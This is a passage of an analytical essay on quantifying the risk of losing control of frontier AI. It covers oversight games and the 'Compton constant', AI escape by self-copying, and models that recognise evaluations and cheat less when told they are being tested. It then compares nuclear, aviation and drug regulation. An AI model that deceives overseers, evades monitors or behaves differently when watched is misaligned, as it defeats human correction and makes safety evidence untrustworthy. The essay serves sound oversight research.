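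Engels and colleagues acknowledge many of these limits. They call their games relatively simple. They prompted models to deceive because they could not retrain the many proprietary models, and they say that a model trained to be adversarial would be more realistic. They tested only single steps of oversight and multiplied the results, which is valid only if the steps are independent. If one overseer misses a flaw and then helps train the next, both may have the same blind spot. They also accept that Chatbot Arena ratings are an imperfect measure of intelligence, partly because votes reflect people's stylistic preferences.

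### Losing a game and losing control

When the overseer loses a round of Backdoor Code, one bad program gets through, and when it loses a debate, it has answered a quiz question wrongly. Either could lead to something serious, but people could normally still find the problem, withdraw the model and repair the damage. Such a loss is closer to the failure of one safety system in a nuclear plant or an aircraft than to an accident.

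How much one failure matters depends on whether the overseer gets another chance to catch the AI. If the AI has to escape detection every time and a single discovery leads to a shutdown, even a poor overseer is useful. An overseer that catches 9.4 per cent of independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten. If one escape is permanent, the same overseer is close to useless, because the AI needs to succeed only once. Both situations are possible. A developer can still catch a model after it leaks a password, but may be unable to stop one that has copied itself to computers the developer doesn't know about.

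Engels and colleagues work out the second case. If developers face a test of oversight at regular intervals τ, and any failure is permanent, the chance of still being in control falls exponentially. When p is the Compton constant, control has a half-life of

t½ = τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p).

With one test a year and p at 90 per cent, the half-life is less than four months, so people would most likely lose control at the first test. At 10 per cent it is 6.6 years, and at 1 per cent 69 years. This matters to regulators because a risk that seems tolerable for one model becomes much less so if companies release a new one every few months. Limiting how often they take the risk helps, as does reducing p. Despite its name, the Compton constant varies with the system, its overseers and the number of attempts.

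The games are better evidence about which oversight methods to use than about absolute probabilities. Engels and colleagues recommend tasks that favour the overseer from the start, and in which greater capability helps the overseer more than the attacker. In debate, greater capability does help the overseer more, at least on the main set of questions they used. On another set, general capability made little difference to either side. A developer could compare methods this way without believing any of the absolute probabilities.

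Later researchers have cited the model, but *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) cites it without testing it. The paper describes its own approach as complementary and uses *conformal* methods, which set a cut-off from past cases so that the error rate on new cases stays below a chosen level, provided the new cases resemble the old ones. A developer would apply the cut-off to an agent while it is working. This is closer to what FLI means by a quantitative guarantee, because the developer chooses the error rate in advance and the method is supposed to maintain it. The need for new cases to resemble old ones is a serious limitation for a system that may behave differently once it knows it can misbehave without consequences.

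### The demand that companies publish the number

Tegmark wants every company building superintelligence to calculate its Compton constant before releasing such a system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told the Guardian. He expects that agreement among several companies' calculations would create the "political will" for international safety rules.

No frontier developer appears to have published such a calculation. The closest is a personal estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said at a Fortune event in 2023 that the risk was 10 to 20 per cent. Tegmark wants calculations to replace estimates of this kind.

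A good argument for the demand is that a company that has to publish a calculation must also write down its assumptions, which outsiders can then challenge. Engels and colleagues published their games, curves and formulas, so readers can see that the 90 per cent figure depends on assuming a hostile AI and a 400-point gap. Readers cannot examine Amodei's 10 to 20 per cent in the same way.

But companies couldn't currently produce comparable estimates of the Compton constant. AI Impacts notes that AI researchers have no agreed method for calculating extinction risk, whereas the Manhattan Project's physicists could work from established theory. A company that wanted a low number could choose Debate, assume a small gap and assign a low probability to hostility. Its competitor could choose Wargames and report 91 per cent for a similar model. A consensus between them would mean little unless somebody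 first fixed the games, the gap and the rules for counting a failure. For now, a regulator would learn more from raw results, such as how often a company's monitors catch its own models when testers tell those models to misbehave.

Companies also have an interest in the answer. Kent describes how, in 1999, physicists reviewed the risk that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York State, would create a form of matter able to consume the Earth. Nobody seriously thought the collider would destroy the world, and the theoretical case for its safety was strong. But in the first version of their report, the physicists called bounds on the risk as weak as 1 in 5,000 "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this, they removed the phrase and said that they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable.

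Kent proposed that society agree on an acceptable bound in advance, and that experts with no stake in the experiment debate whether the project meets it. Tegmark's demand, as he described it to the Guardian, leaves the calculation to the companies and doesn't specify how low the number must be. FLI's tier 2 goes further by requiring national authorities to approve the assessment, but it doesn't set a figure either. It also requires an upper bound on the risk, whereas a Compton constant from games like these would be an estimate, so a company could publish one and still not meet FLI's standard.

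## Can the risk from a frontier AI system be given a number today?

FLI's tier 2 calls for evidence that the probability of major harm is below an authorised level, which is less ambitious than the Compton constant. A developer could produce such a figure now for harms that are frequent and easy to recognise, such as a chatbot revealing a user's password, but nobody can yet do so for rare catastrophes. The available methods are to test the system many times, to ask experts, and to model how the harm would come about.

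### Testing without a failure

Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If p is the true probability of failure on each test, the chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

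For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A bound of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and a bound of 1 in a million takes 3 million. If the model fails once, the developer needs about 4.7 million tests for the 1-in-a-million bound.

A developer can afford to run three million short test conversations, but the resulting bound is per conversation. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day could meet it and still fail 100 times a day. That failure rate might be tolerable for rude answers, but not for working instructions for a bioweapon. If a regulator wants the chance of a catastrophe to be below 1 in 1,000 per year, each trial is a year of running the whole service, and the developer needs 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show that the system meets the limit.

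Because nobody would run trials that could end in a real catastrophe, testers count how often a model completes an earlier step, such as writing code that breaks into a computer. Someone then has to estimate how often that step leads to major harm.

The tests must also resemble real use. Suppose 1 per cent of real requests are of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails on 1 in 100 of those. Its failure rate in use is then at least 1 in 10,000, even if it has passed 3 million tests of other kinds. Attackers make this worse because they look for requests that testers missed.

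### Models that recognise a test

A test that finds no problems is also weak evidence of safety if the model behaves well because it detects that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

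Models also seem to recognise tests without being asked. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of test recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding test, compared with under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude.

A simple model shows what this could do to the bound. Suppose an AI misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real, and it believes that in a fraction r of the tests. Only those rn tests can reveal a failure, so the bound becomes

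p ≈ 3/(rn).

With 3 million clean tests and r at 74 per cent, the bound loosens from 1 in a million to about 1.4 in a million, which hardly matters. If r is 1 per cent, the bound is 1 in 10,000. If the AI recognises every test, there is no bound, however many tests it passes. The regulator doesn't know r, which probably falls with each generation of models.

Evidence so far is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises a test. Anthropic found only modest effects in Claude Sonnet 5, but Fable 5.2, a later model, may be different. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) added a line to a task telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the same line barely affected Fable 5.1. peralice spent only a couple of days on this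 and calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a developer who tested Fable 5.2 only with the line in place would have underestimated cheating on that task by a factor of about five.

Safety tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real work. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted its performance in opposite directions.

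A bound that is too pessimistic protects the public but could keep an acceptable product off the market. A regulator has a larger problem when it doesn't know whether a particular test overstates or understates the risk. In its own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs in 43 per cent of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse. One outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

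OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a partial remedy. The company takes real conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue each one from its original opening, which provides many realistic trials. But people may use a more capable model for different things, so past conversations are an imperfect sample of future ones. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see such data, because users' conversations are private. A national authority checking a tier 2 assessment would need the legal power to see the conversations, or would have to rely on the company's account of them.

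### Asking experts

When there are no useful trials to count, analysts can ask experts for estimates. *Structured expert elicitation* is a set of procedures for doing this with less bias than an ordinary survey. In one version, the IDEA protocol, each expert privately gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. The experts then discuss one another's reasons and estimate again in private, and an analyst combines the final answers.

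American nuclear regulators also use expert elicitation. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) cites this as a precedent and argues that early AI risk models will have to rely heavily on the method because many of the harms have never happened.

A survey by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) comes close to the form of answer that tier 2 needs. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, experts estimated the probability that at least one attack by a worm (a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself) would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Their median estimate roughly tripled when they assumed that the relevant AI capability was widely available. The estimates specify a harm and a period, and comparing them isolates what AI adds. But the median of a small group's guesses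 is not an upper bound. The experts also disagreed about which release policies and safeguards would best reduce the risk.

### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

A *causal risk model* breaks the path to harm into steps, so that experts can estimate each one separately. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that also lobbies on the EU's AI rules, has applied the method to hacking. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, covering attacks from amateur phishing to state espionage. In each one,

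annual damage = attackers × attacks per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

One model covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, in which criminals steal a firm's data, encrypt its systems and demand payment. Murray and colleagues first estimated the damage without AI, mainly from security companies' reports on past attacks, and had an expert review the figures. They assumed ten criminal groups, each making 200 attempts a year. To succeed, a group has to get into the network (60 per cent), run its own code there (50 per cent), gain an administrator's powers (70 per cent) and complete six further steps. Each percentage assumes that the previous step worked, so multiplying all nine gives the chance of success, 6.4 per cent. With average damage of about $0.8 million,

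10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

To connect this to what an AI can do, Murray and colleagues ranked the hacking tasks in two sets, Cybench and BountyBench, by difficulty. They asked how each number in the model would change if criminals had an AI that could solve a given task. A computer then drew values from the experts' ranges 100,000 times and combined them into a distribution of annual damage. The table gives the most likely values, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

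| | Without AI | With the best AI of 2025 | With AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance of getting into the network | 60% (25–90%) | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Annual damage | $102m | $103m ($8.8m–$1.75bn) | $196m ($30m–$2.9bn) |

The first two figures in the bottom row aren't comparable, so the $1 million difference between them doesn't measure what the AI of 2025 added. The $102 million comes from multiplying best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a very lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. Multiplying the most likely AI-assisted values in the same way gives about $260 million. Murray and colleagues warn that combining most likely values like this is statistically unsound, so that figure is useful only for comparison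 with the $102 million.

For the AI of 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. Even that range may be too narrow, because the figures came from five experts simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues invited 43 human specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make about 50 estimates for this one model, so the team tried simulated experts for the other eight. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. The human experts also expected AI to increase total damage far more than the simulated ones did, in some cases by over ten times as much.

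2025 AI increased the risk in seven of the nine models. It reduced the risk in the other two, which cover espionage by top state agencies and ransomware against large firms. Murray and colleagues attribute these reductions partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But the simulated experts also gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. A regulator shouldn't treat the reductions as evidence that AI makes firms safer.

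A model like this lacks several things that a developer would need for a tier 2 submission. It gives average annual damage rather than the probability that damage exceeds some limit, and Murray and colleagues say that experts find the extreme cases hard to estimate. They leave out entirely new kinds of attack and say that covering total cyber risk would take many more models, so adding up their results can't give an upper bound on that risk. They also leave out better defences, which would make the true risk lower. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this time.

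Breaking the problem into steps may not make the answer more accurate, either. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post on the same kind of modelling, cites older studies in which experts did better on narrow questions, but its authors aren't sure the improvement lasts once a model combines the answers. Errors in the same direction multiply, so if the probability for each of the nine steps in the ransomware model is 10 per cent too high, the estimated chance of success is 2.4 times what it should be.

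The method does give people specific estimates to argue about. A critic who thinks ransomware groups make 400 attempts a year can enter that number and see the estimated damage double. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also propose networks of linked probabilities as a basis for limits on AI-assisted hacking.

### Should governments use the numbers?

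The risk of cybercrime is relatively easy to estimate because cybercrime happens all the time. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) consider the hardest case, human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events or by deriving it from a trusted theory. Astronomers do both for asteroids, since they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no similar events and no such theory, so they are left with personal judgement.

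Those judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the best of its kind, AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI causing human extinction before 2100 was 3 per cent. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Among people with strong records in general forecasting, the median was 0.38 per cent. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

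A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show that their estimates of very rare events can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives an answer below 1 per cent. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet it would take around 100 million forecasts to show which of the two was better under one standard scoring rule, and around a trillion under another.

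Their objection is also political. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons, and that a guess expressed as a percentage doesn't qualify. They want policies that would help even if the risk from AI were negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development.

This argument is persuasive about extinction, and it would apply to most estimates of the risk of losing control of an AI. It is much weaker against a bound on ransomware damage, for which there are many past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting for some AI questions, such as benchmark scores and economic effects.

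The main reply is that declining to estimate a risk doesn't avoid a judgement about it. Suppose a regulator expects a new model to bring $10 billion in benefits, and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, approving the model makes sense only if it adds less than 1 in 1,000 to the chance of that catastrophe. A regulator who approves it without an estimate has still acted as if the risk were below that level, and nobody can check the reasoning. Developers also describe risk in words instead of numbers. In 2026 Anthropic changed its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models to "low rather than very low". A reader can't tell whether "low" means 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000.

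The reply shows that an estimate would be useful but doesn't provide one. Knowing that approval requires a risk below 1 in 1,000 doesn't help determine whether the risk is that low.

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of evidence on whoever wants to restrict freedom, while FLI puts it on the developer. So even if both sides agreed that the probability is unknowable, Narayanan and Kapoor would let the developer go ahead and FLI would not. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the risk can't be estimated, tier 2 amounts to a ban on any system whose possible harms include an unprecedented catastrophe.

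Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a compromise in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They accept that a company "necessarily" takes some risk when it releases a model, and they think a limit on risk is the right standard in principle. A stated limit makes it harder for a company to decide after the fact that the risk it found is acceptable. But they consider today's risk estimates highly unreliable, and they worry that a strict limit would reward companies for producing artificially low ones. So they would have companies base release decisions primarily on capability thresholds, and use risk thresholds mainly to help set those. Risk estimates could play a more direct part if they improved, whereas Tier 2 already bases the decision on them.

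SaferAI's ransomware model shows how this could work. Suppose a government will tolerate $150 million a year in ransomware damage to smaller firms. The simulated experts' most likely figure is $103 million with the AI of 2025 and $196 million with an AI that solves the hardest tasks. The government picks the hacking task at which estimated damage crosses $150 million and requires extra safeguards for any AI that can solve it. A developer then only has to run the benchmark, which is far easier than estimating damage. The right threshold would still be uncertain, since the human experts' higher estimates would have put it at an easier task. But officials would have to deal with that uncertainty when they set the threshold, where outsiders can challenge them, instead of in private each time a company wants to release an AI system.

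## Do nuclear power, aviation and drug approval set the precedent that advocates claim?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answers doubts about numerical limits by arguing that other dangerous industries already operate under them. It says American nuclear plants "are only allowed" if government-appointed experts approve a company's study that puts the annual risk of a meltdown below one in a million. It adds that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves only drugs whose side effects are "quantified below an acceptable level". FLI had also named aircraft safety as a model in its 2023 policy.

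The nuclear claim is wrong about both the number and its legal force. The drug claim is half right, since companies must measure side effects but the FDA has no fixed level for them. Aviation comes closest to what FLI describes, although the 2025 standard doesn't mention aviation.

### How engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown

There have been too few meltdowns to estimate the risk by counting them. *Probabilistic risk assessment* instead breaks an accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to count. Analysts draw a *fault tree*, which starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that would cause it. They multiply the probabilities where several failures must all occur and add them where any one would be enough. Adding is accurate enough when the probabilities are small.

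Take an imaginary plant that loses its outside electricity supply once in 25 years. It has two diesel generators, each of which fails to start 1 time in 50. A steam-driven pump can cool the core without them, but it fails 1 time in 10. If the core melts only when both generators and the pump fail, the annual risk from this kind of accident is

0.04 × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 1.6 in a million.

That treats the two generators as independent. Suppose that 1 time in 500 a single cause, such as a flood or a batch of bad fuel, disables both of them. The risk becomes

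0.04 × (0.02 × 0.02 + 0.002) × 0.1 = 9.6 in a million.

One extra branch raised the estimate sixfold. A real assessment has thousands of branches, and an analyst who forgets an important one underestimates the total. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami knocked out the backup power of three reactors.

### What the nuclear regulator requires

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a numerical goal for meltdowns, but it is a hundred times looser than FLI's. The figures below come from *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history that the office of the NRC's expert advisory committee published in 2025.

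| What the goal limits | Limit per reactor per year | How the NRC uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | A benchmark for judging regulations and proposed changes to plants |
| A large release of radiation before people nearby can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 | A guideline for reviewing proposed changes to plants |
| Any large release of radiation | 1 in 1,000,000 | A general guideline from 1986; the NRC gave up trying to define "large" in 1993 |
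| Early death of an average person living within a mile | 0.1 per cent of that person's risk from all other accidents | A health objective for judging whether the regulations are strict enough |

FLI may have taken its figure from the third row, which concerns radiation escaping from the plant. A core can melt without a large release of radiation if the containment building holds. In a country with about 95 reactors that each just met the core-damage benchmark, the chance of a meltdown somewhere in the country would be about 1 in 100 each year. On FLI's figure, it would be about 1 in 10,000.

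None of these numbers is a condition for getting a licence. The law requires "adequate protection" of the public, which Congress left undefined. The NRC presumes that a plant provides this protection if it complies with the agency's regulations. In 1990 the commissioners told their staff that risk assessments were still so uncertain that numerical objectives "should not be used as licensing standards or requirements". NRC policy was to apply the goals generically and "not to make specific licensing decisions". The commissioners also refused that year to set a stricter core-damage limit of 1 in 100,000 for new designs, although the industry had already adopted it as its own target.

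The goals also aren't bounds in FLI's sense. The NRC compares them with a mean estimate of the risk, which can be well below the true risk. In a paper on the goals, NRC staff acknowledged that in practice they had used the goals without stating how confident they were in the results (NRC, 1997).

Nor did companies have to produce a probabilistic assessment before getting a construction permit. Nobody had a method for producing one until 1975, and many of the reactors running today already had permits by then. In 1988 the NRC asked the owner of every plant to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident. It didn't require a probabilistic assessment, though most owners chose to do one.

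Part 50, the older of the two main sets of licensing rules, still doesn't require a full risk assessment. The NRC's 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, sorts possible accidents by how often their first step occurs. The agency explains that sorting them by the whole sequence of failures would typically require a full assessment, a burden it wants to avoid adding. Applicants under Part 52, the newer set, must describe a risk assessment but don't have to meet a numerical threshold.

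FLI's number fits the newest plants better. According to the NRC's history, the estimated risk of new designs is at most a tenth of that for operating reactors. Westinghouse calculates a core-damage risk below one in a million for the AP1000, the design of Georgia's two newest reactors, though the NRC would have accepted a higher risk.

American rules have recently moved a little closer to what FLI describes. In March 2026 the NRC published a third set of rules, Part 53, which applicants may choose instead of the other two, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that risk assessment is "largely complementary" under the older rules but central under Part 53. eCFR's *§ 53.220 Safety criteria for licensing-basis events other than design-basis accidents* requires the applicant's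 measures of risk to satisfy objectives that are "acceptable to" the NRC, but it names no figure. The Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear think tank, complains in *Part 53* that this leaves no clear definition of "safe enough". FLI's tier 2 also lacks a clear definition of this.

### The 1975 study and the accident record

The NRC published the first full assessment, the Reactor Safety Study, in 1975. A team under the MIT engineer Norman Rasmussen put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Their summary compared the danger to the public from 100 nuclear plants with the danger from meteorites.

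In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but couldn't tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low. The group also thought his team had "greatly understated" the margins of error. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

Rasmussen's team did find that the giant pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on contributed less to the risk than small leaks and operators' mistakes, and Three Mile Island was an accident of that kind. In 1987 the NRC's advisory committee wrote of a "fundamental inability to accurately predict and calculate precise values of risk", but it also thought that regulators would make more consistent decisions with risk assessments than without them.

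The accident record fits the NRC's benchmark much better than FLI's figure. Large American power reactors have run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one meltdown. If the true risk had been 1 in a million per reactor-year, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time would have been about 0.5 per cent. At 1 in 10,000, it would have been 39 per cent.

Worldwide, five large power reactors have had severe meltdowns (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima) in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. This record is a good reason not to accept a calculated rate of one per million reactor-years without question. However, it overstates the risk at a modern American plant, because Chernobyl's design would not have got a licence in the United States and owners made safety improvements after each accident.

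The totals also omit some risks. The NRC excluded sabotage from its 1983 goals because it saw "no basis for measuring risk" in that case. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised plant risk assessments for considering only damage to the core and ignoring the danger from used fuel in storage pools. The NRC also has no goal for contaminated land, although its own staff cited Chernobyl as evidence of how much such contamination can harm a society.

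### Aviation has a number, but not for software

US rules require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) interprets this as about one in a billion per flight hour. The manufacturer must show that the design complies before the aircraft can carry passengers.

Regulators derived the figure from accident statistics. Airliners at the time had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. That made one in 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share:

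(1 / 10,000,000) ÷ 100 = 1 in a billion.

Engineers can meet this target for mechanical and electrical parts because they can measure how often the parts fail and install two or three of each important one. Software doesn't wear out. A program either handles a given input correctly or it doesn't, so its failures depend on which inputs it receives. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) explains why nobody can test a program to the standard that aviation sets for hardware.

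If a program fails once per billion hours, a tester running one copy would wait an average of 114,000 years for the first failure. The two NASA researchers use a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. At that rate, testers running 10,000 copies side by side would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

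Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. Programmers could fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experiment, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Alternatively, separate teams could write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. The calculation then depends on the versions failing independently, which experiments gave reason to doubt.

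Slow systems are an exception. If a program receives one input a day and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that testing to their target would take about 16 months. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

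Cheap computing has weakened part of this argument. A company could now run a million copies of a program in simulation and accumulate a billion hours of testing in six weeks. But the simulation would have to include the rare situations that cause failures in real flights, and its designers may not know what those are.

Regulators therefore certify flight software by how its makers developed it. The industry standard, DO-178C, assigns each program to one of five levels according to the worst effect its failure could have. The top level has 71 objectives, which include tracing the code back to written requirements and testing every condition that affects a decision. Meeting all 71 does not give the manufacturer a failure rate. A supplement to the standard lets manufacturers replace some tests with formal proof, which is the best precedent in any of these industries for FLI's tier 3. The supplement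 is optional, though, and it applies to code that people wrote to meet a requirement, whereas nobody can trace a neural network's weights back to a requirement.

The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after false readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The software worked as specified. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise an unintended activation in normal flight and correct it within seconds, so it classed the problem as "major", two grades below catastrophic, and the one-in-a-billion target didn't apply. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees.

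After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying, judging that a warning to pilots would be enough while Boeing prepared the fix. The second crash came about three months later. Commercial flying is still extremely safe, and numerical targets for hardware have probably helped. But on the MAX, the quantitative approach failed where people had to decide how serious a fault was and how to respond to an estimate.

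### Drugs: weighing harm against benefit

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States tests it in stages. In phase 1, between 20 and 100 people, usually healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find a tolerable dose. In phase 2, up to several hundred patients take it, and researchers look for signs that it works. In phase 3, researchers compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment, typically in 300 to 3,000 patients. FDA scientists then review the data, and the company can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

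The FDA asks whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for the patients who would take it. In 1989 it approved clozapine, an antipsychotic that can cause a life-threatening loss of white blood cells in roughly 1 patient in 100. The FDA required regular blood tests and accepted the risk because clozapine helped people with schizophrenia when other drugs had failed, but it would not have accepted the same risk from a headache pill. Since 2012 the law has required the FDA to weigh benefits and risks within a structured framework, which the agency designed to be mainly qualitative.

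The FDA weighs a drug's benefits against its risks, but FLI's tier 2 doesn't take a model's benefits into account. As written, it would hold a model that finds cures for diseases to the same limit on major harm as a model that writes advertisements. FLI could defend this departure from the FDA's example by pointing out that patients choose to take a drug, whereas a catastrophe caused by AI would also harm people who never used it.

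Trials also miss rare harms. Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 patient in 10,000. The chance that none of 3,000 patients in a trial suffers it is

(1 − 0.0001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74.

If a drug caused liver failure in 1 in 10,000 people, the FDA would have about a three in four chance of seeing no cases in a trial of 3,000. By the rule of three, a trial with no cases shows with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. If 2 million people then took the drug, about 200 would have liver failure.

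Something similar happened with troglitazone, a diabetes drug that the FDA approved in 1997. About 2,500 patients had taken it in trials without a case of liver failure. By the time its maker withdrew it in 2000, doctors had reported dozens of cases.

The FDA continues to monitor drugs after it approves them. It can add a warning, restrict who may take a drug, or have it taken off the market. A regulator could do the same with an AI system that runs on its developer's computers, but nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them for download.

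### What carries over to AI

In all three industries, a company needs permission before it exposes the public to its product. It must supply evidence that the product is safe, and officials outside the company review that evidence. These precedents strongly support requiring companies to demonstrate safety, but that requirement does not specify what kind of evidence they must use.

These precedents are much weaker support for a compulsory number. American power reactors ran for almost two decades before anyone could calculate the risk of a meltdown. Aviation regulators exempt software from their numerical target, and the FDA has no general numerical target. The NRC mostly uses its figures to judge its own regulations, then checks whether each plant complies with them. That is a good precedent for Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's proposal to use risk estimates mainly for setting capability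 thresholds.

Independent review is also harder to maintain than FLI's comparison suggests. Boeing's employees did much of the FAA's checking on the MAX. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the NRC announced it would limit its advisory committee's reviews to novel and safety-significant issues, partly to meet the licensing deadlines in a presidential order. The committee's chairman supported the change, and it may be a sensible use of experts' time, but an AI regulator would face the same pressure to approve products faster.

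Risk is also harder to quantify for AI than for any of the three industries. Nuclear engineers can look up how often a type of valve has stuck over several decades and expect much the same next year. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may fail in ways the old one didn't. Aviation regulators could derive their one-in-a-billion target from past crashes, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to start from. A drug company seeks approval for a particular use at a particular dose. Doctors may prescribe the drug for something else, but its possible uses are few compared with what people ask a general AI assistant to do.

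In its 2023 policy, FLI asked AI companies to include deliberate attacks when calculating the probability of harm. The NRC had no basis for making such a calculation about sabotage. It deals with saboteurs through security rules, armed guards and mock attacks on plants, which in FLI's terms provide a qualitative guarantee.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, reached a similar conclusion with Carson Ezell in *FDA for AI?* (2024). They argue that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI badly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, since developers keep modifying models and other companies build on them. The possible harms are also too poorly understood for anyone to assign them meaningful probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell leave room for an approval system later, and expect better testing and experience with milder rules to remove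 some of the obstacles.

FLI replies that companies will develop the methods once the law requires them, in what it calls a "race to the top". Nuclear history partly supports this. When the British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed limits on the frequency of reactor accidents in 1967, nobody could have shown that a plant met them. Eight years later Rasmussen's team had a method, and most plant owners used it within seven years of the NRC's request in 1988. But regulators kept licensing reactors throughout that period, whereas tier 2 would keep an AI system off the market until its developer had a bound.

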